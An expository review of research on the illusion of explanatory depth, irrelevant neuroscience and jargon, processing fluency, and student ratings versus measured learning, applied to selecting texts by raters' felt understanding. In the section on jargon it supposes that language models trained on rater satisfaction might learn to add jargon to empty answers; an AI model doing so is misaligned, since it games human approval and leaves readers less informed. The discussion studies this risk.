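Lawson gave 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to draw in the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair the bicycle, such as a chain that runs around both wheels and would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Forty-four percent made at least one. To check whether the problem was drawing, Lawson also asked them to pick the right frame, pedals and chain from four pictures of each, and 40 percent got at least one wrong. Lawson told a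 second group of 94 beforehand that the test was about how bicycles work, but their error rates were no lower, at 60 percent for the drawings and 55 percent for the pictures. Among 68 cycling enthusiasts, the rates were 9 and 13 percent.

Everyone also rated their knowledge of bicycles from 1 to 7 before the test. In all three groups, people with higher ratings made fewer errors, with correlations between −0.35 and −0.43. Felt understanding therefore accounted for about 12 to 18 percent of the variation in errors. The theory requires this kind of comparison between felt and tested understanding, but these correlations are across different people for one object. Predicting what happens when a reader picks the clearest of a hundred drafts would require the correlation across drafts for the same reader, which could be higher or lower.

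The first group's average rating barely fell, from 4.6 before the test to 4.5 after it, even though they had made many mistakes. Presumably someone who draws the chain around both wheels and sees nothing wrong with it has no reason to lower their rating. The standard procedure can therefore miss the illusion in people who are satisfied with their wrong explanations.

Readers can also overestimate how well they understand a text. Keil cites experiments from the early 1980s by Glenberg, Epstein and colleagues, in which students thought they had understood a passage deeply but had often overlooked outright contradictions in it. These results may matter more for the question of ratings than the bicycle experiments do, because people write passages for others to understand, and spotting contradictions is a basic part of checking a passage.

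### What a lower second rating means

Ratings can also fall for reasons that have little to do with discovering one's ignorance, and *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) discusses several. Participants may interpret the scale differently the second time. At first, they might take "understanding" a zipper to mean knowing roughly what it does, and after the writing task, being able to give the whole causal chain. People also tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a question than later, even if nothing happens in between. And someone who is asked the same question twice may infer that their first answer was too high.

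The crossbow training partly addresses the first worry, because people learn in advance what a 7 requires. To address the others, researchers need a group that rates its understanding twice without explaining anything.

Meyers and colleagues ran three experiments online, with 240, 327 and 264 people. In the first, participants rated how well they understood six devices, such as zippers and helicopters, then explained one of them and rated all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained and for the other five, so failing to explain one device apparently made people less sure they understood the others.

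In the second experiment, some participants copied out a paragraph describing a room instead of explaining a device. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as the ratings of people who explained a device. So about half of the drop in that experiment had nothing to do with explaining. The evidence that explaining caused the rest is strong for the devices that people had *not* explained, but weak for the device they had explained. A difference of the size found for the explained device would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time on the one-sided test reported, and about 9 percent on the usual two-sided test. The third experiment found a similar pattern with devices, natural phenomena such as snow, and political questions such as trade with China.

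The copying group's drop was small (0.10 standard deviations), and most earlier control groups had shown none, so it is unlikely to account for all of the original result. But a study without such a control group can't separate the effect of explaining from the effect of answering twice.

The spread of doubt from one device to others is harder to interpret. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people may hold many separate illusions and generalize from one failure to the rest, or they may be overconfident in general and become less so after a hard writing task. The experiments don't distinguish these explanations, so the researchers suggest adding procedures such as baking cookies to the list. If people started to doubt their baking after failing to explain a zipper, a general loss of confidence would be the more likely cause.

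*It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) suggests that the illusion is separate from general overconfidence. Its three studies, with 607 participants in total, either manipulated or measured how powerful people felt, and they again found the illusion for devices. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion. If the illusion were just general overconfidence, the two should have risen together.

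Wilson repeated the test of transfer with 69 students, who explained six household devices and then re-rated their understanding of six others. Wilson had them rate the devices one at a time, because people who re-rate everything on one page may compare the items. Averaged over all twelve devices, ratings fell from 4.12 to 3.40. They fell further for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones, perhaps because writing an explanation also reminds people of what they do know.

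In a second experiment, 133 students came back after seven to ten days. Their ratings of the devices they had explained had risen slightly but were still clearly below their initial level. Devices introduced in the second session got ratings just as low, and explaining them brought no significant further drop. The students had probably become more cautious in rating their understanding of devices in general, although the new devices may simply have been harder to understand.

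A student who lowers every device's rating by one point has become more cautious about their own knowledge but no more discerning, since the devices stay in the same order. In the model of drafts, selection depends only on how the rater ranks the drafts. These experiments therefore suggest that a rater who has just failed to explain something will give lower scores, but they give no reason to think that the rater will pick better explanations.

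Wilson also considers regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Someone who rates their understanding of a zipper 7 partly by chance will probably rate it lower next time, and someone who rates it 1 partly by chance will probably rate it higher, so the group's average should stay the same unless the experimenters pick items that people had rated highly. Regression is a bigger problem for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that unskilled people overestimate their skills, because those researchers sort people by their test scores, which depend partly on luck. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes some of that effect to regression and says how much is disputed.

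If the drop in ratings reflects real gaps in knowledge, people who write worse explanations should lower their ratings more. In Wilson's first experiment, coders counted the causal links in each explanation, and ratings dropped more for people whose explanations had fewer links. In the second experiment, the number of links didn't predict the drop in the best-fitting model. The only predictor was how complete participants thought their explanations were, which is also a form of perceived understanding.

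The drop in ratings is the best-known sign of the illusion, but it is rather noisy. The contrast with recipes and movie plots is stronger evidence, because writing an explanation or answering the same question again should affect those ratings too. The bicycle errors are stronger still because they don't depend on how people interpret a seven-point scale.

### Policies, and an effect that failed to replicate

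Researchers have since reported the illusion for historical events, economic issues, mental disorders and political policies. The work on policies became famous because it seemed to have a practical use. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments in which people had to explain in detail how a policy would work. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower and their attitudes became more moderate. Listing reasons for their views had neither effect.

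Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the work with preregistered plans and samples of 306, 405 and 343 people. As before, explaining a policy lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but it did not make their positions less extreme. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, the entry for the original paper in an online atlas of replications, lists one other attempt, by Walker and colleagues in 2023, and counts both as failures to replicate. It notes that Walker and colleagues found the opposite of the original effect, with people taking more extreme positions when they articulated their understanding of a policy.

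Replications found the fall in felt understanding but not its effect on opinions. People can evidently learn that they understand a policy less well than they thought and still support it just as firmly. Making evaluators explain an answer before they judge it may therefore not be a good remedy, since they might report less understanding and still prefer the same answer. However, these studies didn't test people evaluating answers, and political opinions may be unusually hard to shift.

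### Search engines and chatbots

Someone who asks a search engine or a chatbot how a zipper works gets an explanation within seconds. Such easy access to explanations could weaken or strengthen the illusion of understanding, and the evidence so far suggests that it strengthens it. Wilson cites a 2015 study of internet use, by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, as finding that people often think they know more about a subject if they believe they can readily find the information online.

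When people rate their own understanding, they may be counting what they could look up, since a person with a phone can explain many things after a minute of searching. The rating becomes a mistake when they have to rely on what they already know, for example to notice that the page they found is wrong.

*Overconfidence without Understanding* tests whether chatbots have a similar effect. The researchers gave 102 university students four questions. One group put the questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, which returned answers the researchers had set beforehand. A second group received the same answers directly, and a third received no material. The students predicted how well they could explain the answers, then wrote their explanations and rated them.

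The gap between the prediction and the later rating was largest in the chatbot group. Those students also wrote less accurate explanations than students who received the texts directly, as judged by coders and by measures of the writing such as length, range of vocabulary and semantic similarity. Both groups got the same texts, so differences in content can't explain the results. Students may read an answer less carefully when it arrives in a chat, or asking the question may make the answer feel partly their own. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

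The study is also small. If the three groups were equal, each had 34 students, and a comparison between two groups of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Small studies that do detect an effect tend to overestimate its size. The gap could also come from a high prediction, a low final rating or both. A low final rating would reflect good judgment, because the students' explanations were in fact worse.

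Even so, this experiment is more relevant to selection than the zipper experiments are. Most of the research on the illusion measures an average overestimate, which by itself has no effect on selection. Here the researchers kept the words fixed and changed only how the students received them, and the overestimate changed too. The students weren't given a choice between the chatbot and the plain text, but if the chatbot also left them feeling better informed, they might well choose it, and a company that went by their choices would then keep the version that taught them less.

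## Experiments on irrelevant technical detail and ease of reading

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, published in 2008 by Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and three other psychologists, tested whether people prefer an explanation that mentions the brain, even when the mention explains nothing. The researchers varied the neuroscience in an explanation separately from its quality. Unlike the work on zippers and bicycles, experiments like this can show which features of a text raise its ratings.

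### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg and colleagues took 18 findings from psychology and wrote four explanations of each. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own point of view, so they project their knowledge onto others. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The other two versions repeated these explanations but added that brain scans trace the effect to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This detail might show where in the brain something happens, but it doesn't explain why people overestimate.

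Participants rated how satisfying they found the explanations, from −3 to 3. Among 81 adults without training in neuroscience, good explanations averaged 0.86 without the brain scans and 0.90 with them, while the average for circular explanations rose from −0.73 to 0.16. The irrelevant neuroscience closed more than half of the gap between a circular explanation and a good one. It also raised the ratings that 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class gave to circular explanations. By contrast, 48 neuroscience experts found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it.

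Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test online with 430 people, who ranged from those without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with little expertise, and experts rated circular explanations lower when they included it. But the experts were not clearly better than anyone else at telling good explanations from circular ones, and some with several years in academia gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3. Expertise apparently kept people from being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience without making them better judges of explanations in general. However, only 84 participants had a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field. In an earlier study that Väth and colleagues cite, experts did clearly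 distinguish the two kinds, rating good explanations 1.53 on average and circular ones −0.66.

The result also depends on the finding being explained. Since 2008, students in a course on good scientific practice at the University of Göttingen have rated the curse-of-knowledge explanations on a scale from −2 to 2. Across 887 students, adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the circular one's. In the online study, average ratings differed about as much between the 18 findings as between good and circular explanations.

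### Brain images, length and more basic sciences

People may trust neuroscience because of its colorful pictures. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave 156 students short articles about invented brain-imaging studies. One article claimed that watching television improves math ability because watching television and doing math both activate the temporal lobe. Students rated the scientific reasoning higher when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. In another experiment, with 108 students, those who saw a brain image were more likely to agree with a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies. The effects were fairly small, between 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations. The smallest, from a comparison with a more abstract map of brain activity, would not be statistically significant in the usual two-sided test.

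Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried to build on this work in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* but couldn't reproduce it. They ran the BBC experiment ten times with a total of 1,971 people. When they pooled their results with the original ones, agreement was 0.07 points higher with the image on a four-point scale, and the data were compatible with no effect.

Michael and colleagues also repeated Weisberg and colleagues' experiment five times, using text alone, and the effect replicated. When they pooled their results with the original, adding neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. This is less than half the 0.89 points in the original study of lay adults, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that the image might add little because the BBC article already contained neuroscience.

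Farah and Hook (2013) raise a different objection to the picture experiments in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*. They argue that a brain image can convey information that a bar chart doesn't, so readers who find it more persuasive for that reason aren't being misled. McCabe and Castel had argued that readers could infer the same information from either picture. Later experiments by Schweitzer and colleagues, described in an essay published by the radio station KNKX (2013), suggest that brain images can still sway people when the images are prominent and people have little other information.

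Adding a sentence about the brain also makes an explanation longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found that length and neuroscience separately raise ratings. Technical vocabulary wasn't necessary, since "brain scans" raised ratings as much as "fMRI imaging". *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features that people like, including more causes and a label that names the phenomenon without explaining it.

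In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues found that college students preferred explanations with irrelevant neuroscience to those with irrelevant social science, or even irrelevant material from prestigious natural sciences. The researchers concluded that the prestige of neuroscience does not easily account for its appeal, and that people may believe the brain is the best explanation for anything mental.

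More broadly, people may like any explanation that refers to a more basic science. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor ordered six fields from least to most basic: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. They wrote explanations that either stayed within a field or mentioned the next more basic one. One finding to be explained was that male anole lizards bob their heads at other males. A circular explanation might be that head-bobbing is common in the mating season, and the version with chemistry added that aggression goes with higher testosterone. The texts for each finding differed in length by no more than four words.

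On a scale from −3 to 3, 259 people rated explanations that mentioned a more basic science 1.26 on average and the others 1.04. Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, a difference more than five times as large. Readers choosing between a good explanation and a bad one with added chemistry would therefore usually pick the good one. Irrelevant detail would matter more when the explanations are about equally good. In social science, though, mentioning psychology lowered ratings. When each field was tested separately, the benefit was statistically clear only for psychology, so the evidence for a general preference is weaker than it appears from the overall average.

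These results may be compatible with those of Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, who added details from different sciences to explanations of findings about the mind. Hopkins and colleagues always added details from the next more fundamental field, which may be the only one people find relevant.

Attempts to replicate the general preference have largely failed. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in its atlas of replications, records one failed attempt to replicate the journal version of this work. That attempt also found no clear difference between good and bad explanations, so it may not have been sensitive enough. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*. They found no effect in three preregistered experiments that used similar and sometimes identical materials,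 and they suggest that the effect may be weaker than previously thought or may be changing over time.

The evidence is stronger for neuroscience. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants in total. They found a mild effect that was very unlikely to be due to chance but varied a lot between studies. It was stronger for text than for brain images, and stronger for people's satisfaction and sense of having understood than for jury verdicts or judgments of how convincing something was. It was also stronger when the same person saw material with and without neuroscience. Choosing between explanations side by side, as raters do in RLHF, may therefore give irrelevant detail more influence.

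### An equation that means nothing

Math, like neuroscience, can impress people who don't understand it. In *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), 200 people with postgraduate degrees judged the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among islanders and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random. The sentence mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols didn't correspond to anything in either abstract.

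| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

Individual judgments varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points. If they followed a bell curve, about 59 percent of participants would have preferred the abstract with the equation, compared with 50 percent if the equation had no effect. Having read more than a hundred research reports did not protect participants from this effect. Training in mathematics might, but Eriksson notes that graduates in different fields also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not test their mathematical skill.

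### Ease of reading

Many experiments on processing fluency have found that people judge material more favorably when it is easy to process. An unexplained equation makes an abstract harder to read, so one might expect it to lower the abstract's ratings.

In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read. People were somewhat more likely to call a statement true when it was easy to read. Lynn Hasher and colleagues had found a similar effect of repetition in 1977, when people rated plausible statements as more likely to be true if they had encountered them in an earlier session. Familiarity is often a sensible cue, since people probably hear true claims about capital cities more often than false ones. But in 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to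 people who knew the correct answer. Knowledge may therefore protect people less against the effects of ease of processing than against those of irrelevant neuroscience.

Fluency also affects how well people think they have learned something. Matthew Rhodes and Alan Castel had people study words in large or small type and predict which they would remember. People expected to remember the large words better, but recalled both about equally well. Large type was therefore gloss in the strict sense. However, the study tested only memory for words, which is a very limited form of understanding.

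In 2006 Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether long words make a writer seem intelligent. He replaced many of the words in graduate school application essays with longer ones from a thesaurus. Readers found the altered essays harder to follow and were less inclined to admit the applicants. A thesaurus can suggest words that don't fit, so he also used two existing translations of a passage by Descartes. Readers of the more difficult translation thought the author less intelligent. Readers also judged an author less favorably when the text was in an awkward typeface.

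*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports an experiment with 650 people in which jargon made scientific text harder to process, even when the terms were defined. Jargon also affected how strongly readers identified with the scientific community, which in turn affected how well they felt they understood the material.

### Why both plain words and jargon can raise ratings

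Oppenheimer's readers penalized difficult language, but Weisberg's and Eriksson's rewarded technical material that they could hardly have understood. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, noticed that studies with opposite results tended to differ in three ways. When jargon helped, researchers had usually added it to poor explanations and asked readers how satisfying the explanations were. When it hurt, researchers had usually replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and asked how comprehensible they were.

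They varied all three in experiments with more than 700 people each. One explanation concerned a supposed link between scented candles and bladder cancer. In the circular version, burning the candles simply changes how bladder cells replicate. In the complete version, the candles release chemicals that attach to genetic material and damage it, so that cells multiply out of control. The jargon included "base excision repair", one way cells repair DNA. The table gives average ratings of the plain explanations on a seven-point scale, and the estimated change when jargon was added to them or replaced plain words.

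| Explanation | Satisfaction: plain | Jargon added | Jargon in place of plain words | Comprehensibility: plain | Jargon added | Jargon in place of plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | 4.25 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Partial | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

The changes of −0.10, −0.02 and −0.08 could easily be due to chance. Jargon made only circular explanations more satisfying, and it did not make any explanation seem easier to follow. Readers can evidently find the same text more satisfying but less comprehensible, so a developer could select different texts depending on which question about felt understanding they ask.

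Oppenheimer's results fit this pattern, since he replaced plain words in texts that were already complete. Eriksson's results fit less well, because he added an equation to abstracts of good papers. But an abstract leaves out most of the reasoning, and readers may have assumed that the equation supplied some of it.

Cruz and Lombrozo argue that when readers notice a missing step in a circular explanation, they assume that an unfamiliar term fills the gap. In further experiments, people reported fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this statistically accounted for much or all of the gain in satisfaction. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also worked, so readers can't have been learning from what the terms meant. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did so even in complete explanations, where satisfaction did not rise.

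Readers influenced by jargon are not necessarily irrational. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that readers may take a technical term as a sign that somebody else understands the matter, and jargon made people more inclined to consult an expert before accepting an explanation. Like Keil's defense of shallow knowledge, this argument holds only if some expert could supply the understanding readers lack.

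They also suggest that language models might learn to add jargon because people respond well to it. Judging by their ratings, training on satisfaction would encourage this in answers that don't explain anything, but not in complete answers, since jargon didn't raise the ratings of those. A circular explanation with jargon still averages about 3.5, well below the 4.4 for a complete explanation without it. Selecting answers by satisfaction should therefore favor a real explanation if one is among the candidates, and jargon if none is.

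Jargon raised ratings less after people had explained things themselves. In one experiment, 512 people rated circular explanations with and without jargon, wrote their own explanations, and rated the originals again. The advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to about 0.5. A follow-up question about the missing mechanism also reduced it. Explaining lowered ratings of the versions with jargon and slightly raised ratings of the versions without it, so it might change which text people choose, unlike the general drop in ratings in the zipper experiments.

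Most participants couldn't reproduce the jargon they had read. Among those who wrote good explanations, only 22 percent of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any. When people left the jargon out, their predictions before writing of how good their explanations would be barely correlated with other people's ratings (0.06). The correlation was 0.16 for predictions made after writing. This analysis of correlations was exploratory. Cruz and Lombrozo had expected jargon to make people overrate their explanations, but people underrated them in every condition.

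### Making text harder to read

If ease leads people to stop checking, as Nguyen argues about clarity, making a text harder to read might lead them to think more carefully. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 students three short math problems that have tempting wrong answers. Students who read them in a faint, small typeface solved more of them. In 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled this result with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that the difficult type slowed people down slightly but did not help them solve the problems.

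Connor Diemand-Yauman and colleagues made a similar proposal for teaching in 2011, when they reported that students remembered more from materials in unusual typefaces. In 2018 Heping Xie and colleagues combined the research on learning from hard-to-read text and found no average effect on memory or on the ability to apply the material. Hard-to-read text did make people study longer and expect to have learned less. A typeface can therefore raise or lower how well people think they understand a text without changing how well they do on a test. Making every answer slightly unpleasant to read would probably lower people's confidence without helping them find the errors.

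### Testing what readers learned

Researchers who study the similarly named *seductive details* effect measure learning rather than the appeal of an explanation. A seductive detail is an interesting aside that doesn't help explain the main subject. In a lesson on how lightning forms, it might be a story about a golfer who was struck. In 1998 Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer found that students who read such asides remembered fewer of the main ideas and solved fewer new problems. A 2020 meta-analysis by NarayanKripa Sundararajan and Olusola Adesope put the average loss at about a third of a standard deviation.

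Irrelevant neuroscience looks like part of the explanation, whereas the golfer is obviously a digression. A text could have both effects, so that readers like it more but learn less from it, but most experiments on irrelevant neuroscience can't show this because they collected only ratings.

*Motivated to learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2022) also tested what people had learned. In one experiment, participants read good and bad explanations, with or without irrelevant details from a more basic science, and later tried to recall them. The details made the explanations more satisfying and made people think they had learned more that was relevant to the question. They increased perceived learning about four-fifths as much as reading a good explanation instead of a bad one did. Good explanations also improved recall, but the irrelevant details did not, and if anything people recalled slightly less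 when the details were included.

The details therefore made explanations more satisfying without helping people learn, at least as measured by recall. When Liquin and Lombrozo controlled for perceived learning, the details had no remaining effect on satisfaction. In another experiment, they gave people a sham assessment, then randomly labeled explanations as ones that person would learn a lot or a little from. The results indicated that believing one has learned something itself increases satisfaction, though some participants may have given the ratings they thought the researchers expected.

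Across several of the experiments, satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to what people had learned. In the recall experiment, people were more satisfied with the good explanations they later remembered than with those they forgot, but bad explanations showed no such difference. People may therefore judge their learning fairly well only when there is something to learn. Recall is a limited test, however, since someone could repeat the circular account of the curse of knowledge word for word without knowing why the curse occurs.

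## Classroom studies that compare rated learning with measured learning

Nearly every college and university in North America asks students to rate their teachers, according to *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017). Students rate things like how clearly a teacher explains and how well the course is organized, and universities use the averages when they decide whom to hire, promote or pay more. The practice spread in the late 1960s and early 1970s, so for half a century universities have selected teachers partly by how well students feel they understand. Students also take exams, which give researchers a separate measure of what they learned.

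### Smooth and halting lecturers

In 2013 Shana Carpenter and colleagues made two videos of an instructor explaining why calico cats are nearly always female. The short explanation was the same in both, but in one she stood upright, made eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes, and in the other she slumped, looked away and spoke haltingly from notes. Students who watched the smooth version expected to remember about twice as much as those who watched the halting one, but a few minutes later both groups recalled about the same amount. In a second experiment, students could study a written script after the video. They again rated the smooth instructor as better prepared and more effective, but learned no more from her.

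The experiments had only 42 and 70 participants, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit for learning. A roughly one-minute video about cats is also not much like a course. *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) therefore used a 22-minute lecture. The smooth version again earned the instructor higher ratings but did not consistently raise test scores, and this time students were not more confident overall about what they had learned. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning* (Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues) did find that students were more confident.

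Smooth delivery is a kind of processing fluency. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) report in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* that it can help students learn, perhaps because they stop paying attention to a lecturer who stumbles. But in these experiments, smooth delivery raised the instructor's ratings more reliably than it raised test scores.

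### Lectures and active classes

How much students feel they have learned and how much they learn as measured by tests can also move in opposite directions. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors with active classes, in which students worked on problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solution. Almost 150 students in introductory physics at Harvard had one class of each kind. The researchers chose at random which topic each student studied actively, and used the same content and handouts for both kinds of class. After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture" and took a test.

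Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after active classes, but rated both their own learning and the teaching about half a standard deviation lower. Choosing between the two methods by these ratings would therefore have meant choosing the less effective one. The researchers got the same result in two successive semesters, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. They suggest that students mistake the extra mental effort of an active class for a sign that they are learning badly. When students watch an expert solve a problem smoothly at the board, they don't have to make that effort, so they don't find out that they couldn't have solved it themselves.

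A similar experiment in a medical school produced a different result for felt learning. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) taught 146 second-year students about high blood pressure one day and electrocardiograms the next. Each student had one topic as a lecture and the other as an interactive session. For each topic, both formats used the same slides, cases and questions. The people who wrote the tests never saw the teaching materials. Interactive sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and felt learning by 0.56.

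Active teaching doesn't always feel worse. The discussions in the medical school lasted only a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer, so students may not have struggled long enough to feel discouraged. They had also done team-based work the year before, which may also help explain this.

Even here, the ratings were a poor guide to who had benefited. The interactive session raised test scores by about 0.48 standard deviations among students with below-median grades. Among students with above-median grades, it raised scores by only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance, but their ratings of how much they had learned rose by 0.48.

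Other comparisons are less informative. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5 percent of students in courses with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in lecture courses, but these are survey answers from courses that may have differed in other ways. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) reports more knowledge and confidence after active workshops but no better evaluations, though only 39 students completed the questionnaire.

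### Later courses at the US Air Force Academy

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) measured whether students could use what they had learned a year later, which tests taken minutes after a class can't show. They used records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy's rules made the study close to an experiment. A computer assigned students to sections of the introductory calculus course at random, apart from spreading women and recruited athletes evenly, so good students couldn't seek out good professors. All sections had the same syllabus and exams. Professors divided the grading by question, with one marking the first question for everyone and another marking the second, so a lenient professor couldn't favor their own students.

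Students then had to take courses that build on calculus, such as aeronautics and electrical engineering, even if they planned to major in the humanities. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how much each calculus professor raised students' scores in calculus and how much the professor raised the same students' scores in the later courses. They compared both estimates with the professor's average student ratings.

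The table shows the difference in each effect associated with a one-point higher rating. The differences are in standard deviations across professors.

| What students rated | Effect on calculus scores | Effect on later courses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-organized instruction | +0.51 | −0.46 |
| Value of the questions and problems raised | +0.70 | −0.59 |
| Knowledge of the material | +0.56 | −0.44 |
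| The course as a whole | +0.49 | −0.39 |
| Amount learned | +0.59 | −0.47 |
| Effectiveness in helping the student learn | +0.54 | −0.45 |

Professors whom students rated as clearer thus taught students who did better in calculus and worse in later courses. The professor who ranked last for performance in later courses had the sixth-best ratings. The link between higher ratings and better calculus results is statistically significant at the 5 percent level for all six questions, but the link with worse later results is significant for only three. The six questions also aren't independent evidence, since students who like a professor tend to give high marks on all of them.

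Suppose a department promotes the highest-rated of ten calculus professors. Ratings had a rank correlation of 0.36 with professors' effect on calculus scores and −0.31 with their effect on scores in later courses. If we treat these as ordinary correlations and apply the earlier model of selecting among drafts, the promoted professor is on average about 0.55 standard deviations better than the typical professor by calculus results and 0.48 worse by later results. The later results are therefore an example of the case in which the top-rated candidate is worse than one picked at random. The loss per student is small because calculus professors differed little in their effect on later scores. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised those scores by only about 0.05 standard deviations of student performance, so the promotion would lower each student's later scores by about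 0.024 standard deviations on average.

Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones, whose students did better in calculus but worse later, may have taught mainly what it covered. More experienced professors may have taught the subject more broadly. Alternatively, students who did badly in calculus may have worked harder afterwards to repair their grades, so their later scores would partly reflect that effort rather than the calculus professor's teaching.

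*Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (Kornell and Hausman, 2016) describes a similar study by Braga and colleagues at Bocconi University in Italy. About 1,200 students took fixed sequences of courses in management, economics or law. Lower-rated teachers again contributed less to results in their own course and more to results in later ones. Three other studies found that ratings did not predict later performance, but the students in those studies had not been assigned at random.

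Kornell and Hausman suggest that the better teachers created what psychologists call desirable difficulties, which slow students down at first but help them later. For example, students make more mistakes on a problem set that mixes several types of problem than on one that drills a single type, but they do better on a later test. Students tend to judge such methods by the mistakes they make during practice. Other difficulties, such as a badly organized lecture, don't help students learn.

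### Ratings and exams across many courses

Most research on student ratings compares them with exam scores from the same course. Researchers take a course with many sections, which have different teachers but the same final exam, and check whether the sections that rate their teachers higher also score higher on the exam. In *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, Cohen (1981) combined 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam scores. Defenders of ratings relied on this figure for decades.

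Uttl and colleagues argue that small studies inflated the correlation between student ratings and measured learning. Many of the courses had fewer than ten sections, and a correlation based on so few can vary widely by chance. Two courses with five sections each had correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. If journals prefer clear positive results, correlations that are high by chance are more likely to be published than the rest. Uttl and colleagues collected 97 studies and found an average correlation of 0.23, which fell to 0.12 after a correction for this bias. In the 34 studies that took account of students' prior knowledge or ability, the corrected correlation was −0.06, with a 95 percent interval from −0.17 to 0.07.

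The correlation can be low even if students judge teaching well, because a section's exam average depends mostly on things other than the teacher. In Carrell and West's estimates, differences between calculus professors account for only about 4 percent of the variation between classes of 20 students, after adjusting for the students' backgrounds. Even a rating that perfectly tracked the professor's contribution would therefore correlate at only about 0.21 with the class average. For professors of later courses, who differed more, the correlation would be about 0.54. Compared with 0.21, a correlation of 0.12 is respectable, but the estimate of about zero in studies that control for ability is harder to explain this way.

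Benton and Li (2019) defend ratings in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*. They object that Carrell and West assume without evidence that professors can raise their ratings by inflating grades or cutting content, and they suspect the study was intended to attack ratings. Benton and Li work for the IDEA Center, which runs its own ratings survey. Their objection concerns the study's introduction, and it wouldn't change the results in the table even if it were correct.

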